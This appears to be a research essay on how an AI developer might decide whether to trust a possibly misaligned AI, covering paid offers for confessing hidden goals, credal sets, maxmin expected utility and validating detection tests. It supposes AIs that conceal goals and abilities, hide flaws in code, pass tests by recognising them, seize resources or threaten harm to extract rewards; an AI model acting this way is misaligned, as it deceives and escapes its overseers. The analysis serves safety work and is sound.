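A developer could offer an AI a reward for admitting that it is misaligned, instead of trying to catch it. The reward might be a donation to a fund that spends money on whatever the AI values, as long as this harms nobody. In return, the AI would explain its goals and perhaps help to supervise other AIs. If misaligned AIs accept the offer and aligned ones truthfully say that they have nothing to disclose, the developer can tell them apart.

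The offer can work on a partly opposed AI, but not on a hostile one, which has nothing to trade with the developer.

This limits what the developer can learn from silence. Suppose the developer has credences of 0.7 that the AI is aligned, 0.2 that it is partly opposed and 0.1 that it is hostile, and that every partly opposed AI accepts the offer. Of the AIs that stay silent, 12.5 per cent are hostile, up from 10 per cent before the offer, so the developer should treat them with caution. But it can switch to equilibrium play with those that disclosed. The average payoff before rewards rises from 3.4 to 4.0, so a reward is worth offering if it lowers the developer's payoff by less than 3 for each AI that accepts.

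The offer is worth more to a developer that has already ruled out hostility, so offers and tests for hostility work best together. With credences of 0.8 for aligned and 0.2 for partly opposed, the developer can cooperate fully with silent AIs, and the offer raises the average payoff from 6.8 to 9.2. The developer could then pay up to 12 for each disclosure without ending up worse off.

An AI accepts an offer if the reward, multiplied by the chance that the developer will deliver it, is worth more than staying hidden. Suppose a hidden AI thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of seizing something worth 500 to it, so staying hidden is worth 5. If it fully trusted the developer, a reward slightly above 5 would be enough, but if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will keep its word, the reward must exceed 10. Smaller rewards are enough for AIs that have little chance of getting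 their way by force, and for AIs with modest wants. An AI that values every additional resource as much as the last may hold out for more than anyone would offer.

The AI has good reasons to doubt the promise. Developers routinely test models with invented scenarios, and an offer of payment for a confession looks like one. Once the AI has confessed, the developer has what it wanted and could retrain the AI without paying. The AI may not even remember the conversation. A developer could make the promise more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee in advance, keeping smaller promises first, and publicly committing never to use a fake offer as a trap. However, that commitment would rule out a kind of test that might have caught some schemers.

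The developer could also promise to reward an AI later if evidence shows that it was misaligned but chose not to sabotage its work. The AI could then benefit without exposing itself. But it would have no reason to disclose anything now, so the promise may improve its behaviour without giving the developer any evidence.

Even a sincere confession may be weak evidence, because an AI without secret goals could say the same thing. A sceptical executive may conclude that the AI is playing a role. The developer could pay a small amount for a confession and much more for evidence that staff can check, such as a flaw the AI hid in a program or an ability it concealed in tests. An AI that has its own goals but has not yet acted on them may have no such evidence.

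Aligned AIs may also confess falsely, because they are eager to please, are mistaken about their own goals, or want the money for a good cause. Suppose half of partly opposed AIs and 5 per cent of aligned ones confess. If 200 of 1,000 AIs are partly opposed and the rest are aligned, 100 confess truthfully and 40 falsely, so 29 per cent of the confessions are wrong. Among the AIs that stay silent, about 12 per cent are partly opposed, slightly above the 10 per cent at which full cooperation becomes the best choice.

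Rewarding an AI for admitting to misaligned goals could also encourage those goals. If training favours models that collect the reward, it may produce more models that admit to misaligned goals, or more models that have them. An AI that learns its developer will reward it for not causing harm also has a reason to threaten harm. The developer can reduce both problems by keeping the rewards out of training and by rewarding only information about goals the AI already has, never a promise to refrain from harm.

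## Choosing when no single credence can be defended

A switching credence of 1/16 helps a developer only if it knows whether its own credence is above or below 1/16. Test results raise or lower a credence, but Bayes' rule requires a starting credence. An insurer can get one by counting past fires. A developer would have to count how often training like its own has produced a hostile AI, and nobody has such a record. Two careful people could therefore start at 2 per cent and 20 per cent, which call for opposite strategies with the payoffs in the table.

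The developer could use the midpoint, 11 per cent, but that would imply that the developer knows more than it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. A credence of one half in heads seems right for both, although only the first has evidence behind it. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference in evidence matters when the coins are next tossed, because a head should barely change the first credence but should change the second much more. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who has to bet on the second coin now.

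A *credal set* is a range of probabilities used in place of a single credence when the evidence doesn't support one. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each have precise credences and update them by Bayes' rule. The committee as a whole represents what one person or company believes. If every member favours the same strategy, the developer can adopt it. If the members' credences that the AI is hostile range from 2 to 20 per cent, and they favour different strategies as a result, the developer needs a further rule to choose between them.

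### Two meanings of "worst case"

Two rules for this situation protect the developer against different worst cases. The maxmin strategy guards against the AI's worst reply and uses no probabilities, whereas *maxmin expected utility* guards against the worst probability in the credal set. To apply the second rule, the developer works out each strategy's expected payoff under every probability in the set, then picks the strategy whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

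| Strategy | Payoff after the worst reply | Expected payoff at 20% | Expected payoff at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious play | 0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Equilibrium play | −30 | −0.4 | 6.3 |
| Cooperative play | −90 | −10 | 8.0 |

Both rules lead to caution here, but they would lead to different strategies if the upper end of the range were 4 per cent instead of 20. The lowest expected payoff would then be 6.0 for cooperation, 5.5 for equilibrium play and 3.8 for caution, so maxmin expected utility would lead to cooperation. The maxmin strategy would still be caution, because the developer could lose 90 if the AI were hostile.

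If p is the credence that the AI is hostile, cooperation has an expected payoff of 10 − 100p and caution has 4 − 4p. Both fall as p rises, so both are lowest at the upper end of the range, u. Maxmin expected utility therefore permits cooperation instead of caution only when

**10 − 100u > 4 − 4u, which means u < 1/16**

This is the ordinary switching credence, applied to the most worried member of the committee, so the lower end of the range has no effect. The same is true for equilibrium play, which replaces caution when u is below 1/11 and is replaced by cooperation when u is below 1/21. If the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent, the most worried member is certain that the AI is hostile, and the two rules lead to the same choice.

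In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy five conditions chooses as if following this rule with some set of probabilities. The distinctive condition, *uncertainty aversion*, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

A puzzle published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 shows why someone might want the mixture. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on either blue or yellow wins with a probability between 0 and 2/3. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between blue and yellow wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Maxmin expected utility can explain both preferences together, which no single probability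 for blue can do.

A developer can have a precise credence that its AI is aligned and still need a credal set. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of alignment but cannot say how the other 10 per cent divides between partly opposed and hostile AIs. Maxmin expected utility treats the whole 10 per cent as hostile. Under this rule, the developer should be cautious until it can put a tighter upper bound on the probability that the AI is hostile.

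### What a test does to a range

To update a credal set, the developer applies Bayes' rule to each probability in it. Suppose the set runs from 2 to 20 per cent, which is too wide to settle the choice of strategy, and the developer runs the test with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. A clean result lowers the upper end to 2.7 per cent, and cooperation is then the better choice at every probability in the set. A flag raises the lower end to 16 per cent, and caution is then better at every probability.

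Now suppose the test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Sensitivity | Range before the test | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known to be 90% | 2–20% | 0.2–2.7% | 16–69% |
| Between 50% and 90% | 2–20% | 0.2–12% | 9–69% |

At 50 per cent sensitivity, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 5/9, which leaves the upper end at 12 per cent. That is too high even for equilibrium play, so a developer using maxmin expected utility stays cautious whatever the test shows. Doubt about sensitivity weakens the evidence from a flag much less. A test that catches only half of hostile AIs still flags them five times as often as aligned ones, and a flag leaves every credence in the set above 1/11.

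### Giving the best case some weight

Maxmin expected utility lets the most worried member decide everything. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a less extreme rule in 1951, which gives a weight of α to an option's worst case and 1 − α to its best. With the range from 2 to 20 per cent, the developer would score each strategy by

**α × lowest expected payoff + (1 − α) × highest expected payoff**

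Cooperation, for example, scores −10α + 8(1 − α). Because each strategy's payoff is linear in the credence, the developer in effect acts on a credence of 0.02 + 0.18α. It should cooperate if α is below about 0.15, use equilibrium play if α is between 0.15 and 0.39, and be cautious if α is higher. Equal weights (α = 0.5) give a credence of 11 per cent, the midpoint of the range, and so lead to caution.

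The weight does not respond to evidence as a credence does. With a range from 0 to 100 per cent, a developer with a weight of 0.2 makes the same cautious choice as one with a precise credence of 20 per cent. If the AI then gets a clean result on the 90 per cent test, the second developer's credence falls to 2.7 per cent and that developer cooperates. The first developer stays cautious. Its range doesn't change, because Bayes' rule never changes a credence of 0 or 1. Its weight doesn't change either, because it expresses how much the developer wants to guard against its own ignorance, and a test result is not evidence about that.

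Fudenberg and Liang put a weight on the worst case that can be read as the probability that an AI is misaligned. They also consider a variant based on Hurwicz's rule, in which the designer weighs the least and most favourable facts about the patients. The designer would not know these facts even if the AI were certainly aligned.

### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can also widen a credal set. In *dilation*, which Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed in 1993, the range of credences widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

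*Can free evidence be bad?* gives an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly one half, because any surplus of black in one urn is a shortage in the other. But once you learn which urn the coin chose, whichever it is, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, since that urn might hold no black marbles or ten.

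Suppose you can bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Before you know the urn, the bet has an expected payoff of 1, so you take it. Once you know the urn, the expected payoff lies between −1 and 3, so under maxmin expected utility you refuse the bet and get 0. If you foresee this, you will pay any amount less than 1 not to be told. By Good's theorem, someone with precise credences would never pay to avoid free evidence.

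Evidence about an AI dilates a credence when it clearly bears on the AI's goals but the developer can't tell in which direction. For example, the word "fake" in a J-lens reading can accompany either committing a deception or detecting one. Suppose a tool gives every AI one of two readings, A or B. One reading appears in 75 per cent of hostile AIs and 25 per cent of aligned ones, and the other appears in the rest, but the developer doesn't know which is which. The developer starts with a precise credence of 4 per cent that its AI is hostile. If the AI gets reading A, the credence becomes 11.1 per cent if A is the bad sign and 1.4 per cent if it is the good one. Reading B leads to the same two figures.

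Before using the tool, the developer would cooperate, for an expected payoff of 6. After either reading, the upper end of its range is 11.1 per cent, so under maxmin expected utility it would be cautious, for an expected payoff of 3.84. It would therefore give up as much as 2.16 in expected payoff to avoid using a free tool.

A developer might avoid this loss by deciding beforehand to ignore the reading. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that people who represent their uncertainty with a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant. In the example, cooperating whatever the tool shows has an expected payoff of 6, whichever reading is the bad sign. But the plan is hard to keep, because once the tool has shown A, somebody at the company will point out that A may be the bad sign, and the company's own rule treats that as a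 reason to stop cooperating.

*Can free evidence be bad?* recommends a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if some other option does better under every probability in the set. The paper proves that this rule never *requires* anyone to give something up to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to. After reading A, the developer would be allowed either to cooperate or to be cautious, so it could use the tool and carry on as before. But the rule would not determine which it should do.

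### Objections to using a range

Critics object more broadly that people with credal sets make series of choices that defeat each other, and refusing free evidence is one example. The philosopher Adam Elga gave another in 2010. Somebody offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. On its own, each bet might have an expected loss of 10, so a cautious person could refuse both. Yet accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga concluded that rational credences must be precise.

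The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the argument because some rules for choosing with credal sets forbid refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged. It adds that the lack of a good rule would not show that the beliefs themselves were faulty. For a developer, the example is mainly a reason to consider connected decisions together. Each bet looks dangerous alone, but someone who follows maxmin expected utility and knows the second bet is coming will take both, because each offsets the other's risk. The reverse can happen with permissions, since two that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

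Another complaint is that ranges lead to paralysis, since the developer still has to act when the committee disagrees about which strategy is better. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* answers this with two standards. A choice is objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's. The first standard can leave a choice open, but the second always settles it. With a range from 2 to 20 per cent, caution is only subjectively rational, so the developer can defend it as prudent but shouldn't claim that the evidence shows cooperation to be a mistake. A flag from the 90 per cent test would make caution rational by both standards.

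Paralysis is a more serious problem if the range is so wide that evidence can't narrow it. A range from 0 to 100 per cent stays that wide after any number of clean results, a problem that philosophers call *belief inertia*. A developer that refuses to rule out certain hostility therefore can't be persuaded by any test. Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on imprecise probabilities, thought such inertia appropriate for complete ignorance but noted that slightly narrower ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if the developer admits a 1 per cent chance of alignment, the upper end starts at 99 per cent, and four independent clean results from the 90 per cent test bring it below 1/16.

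The ends of the range are also arbitrary. If nobody can justify a credence of 11 per cent over 12, nobody can justify an upper end of 20 per cent over 25 either. But the developer doesn't need an exact figure if the decision is the same either way. After a clean result from the test with 90 per cent sensitivity, cooperation beats caution for any initial upper end below 37.5 per cent, so staff who disagree about whether it should be 20 or 30 per cent don't have to settle the dispute. If the sensitivity might be only 50 per cent, the initial upper end would have to be below 10.7 per cent, and far more people could reasonably object to a figure that low. The developer may then gain more from studying the test than from arguing about the initial credence.

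### Testing the test

Suppose a developer choosing between caution and cooperation acts on a credence of 20 per cent and thinks the test is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 90 or 50 per cent. The average is 70 per cent, below the break-even sensitivity of 76 per cent, so a single run is worth nothing. The developer could run the test twice, or it could first *validate* the test (find out how sensitive it is) and then run it once.

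| Plan | Value if the two runs are independent | Value if the second run always repeats the first result |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run | 0 | 0 |
| Two runs | 1.55 | 0 |
| Validation, then one run | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Validation has a one-in-two chance of showing that the test's sensitivity is 90 per cent. A run would then be worth 2.52, so validation is worth 1.26 on average. If the two runs are independent given the AI's type and the test's sensitivity, running the test again is worth slightly more than validation. If an AI that passes once will always pass, a second run is worth nothing, and validation is the better choice. Repeated passes of this kind are likely when hostile AIs pass because they recognise the test. Validation can also be useful for testing later AIs, while another run provides evidence only about the present one.

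Validation has value only if it could change how the developer uses the test. If the developer already knows that the sensitivity is between 80 and 95 per cent, it will cooperate after a clean result with or without validation. In the example, the value of validation peaks at 1.64, when the developer is 65 per cent confident that the sensitivity is 90 per cent. At that level of confidence, it is indifferent between acting on a clean result and ignoring it. Doubt about a test's accuracy does not by itself make free evidence harmful to someone with precise credences. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the standard theorem to uncertain evidence, represented by likelihood ratios.

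A developer that follows maxmin expected utility would judge the plans differently. Validation guarantees no gain, because it might show that the sensitivity is only 50 per cent, in which case one run would still be worth nothing. Three independent runs are worth at least 1.25 even at that sensitivity. If the developer can't count on the runs being independent, neither plan guarantees a gain, and the developer will value validation only if it gives some weight to the chance that the test is good.

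Validation can be worth much more when evidence dilates a credence. In the example with readings A and B, learning which reading is the bad sign would raise the expected payoff from 3.84 to 7.26, because the developer could then cooperate after the good sign and be cautious after the bad one. That is 1.26 more than it would expect without the tool, which it would otherwise have preferred to avoid.

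Researchers can validate a test by running it on models they have deliberately made hostile, and a small number of models may be enough. Suppose a developer thinks the test is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 90 per cent or 50 per cent. Catching exactly nine out of ten hostile models is about 40 times as likely at the higher sensitivity, so that result would raise the developer's confidence in the 90 per cent figure from 50 to 98 per cent. But this applies only to models like those ten, and the developer's own AI may be harder to catch. Testing a hundred more models of the same kind would not show whether it is, so the researchers should instead build some that are harder to catch.
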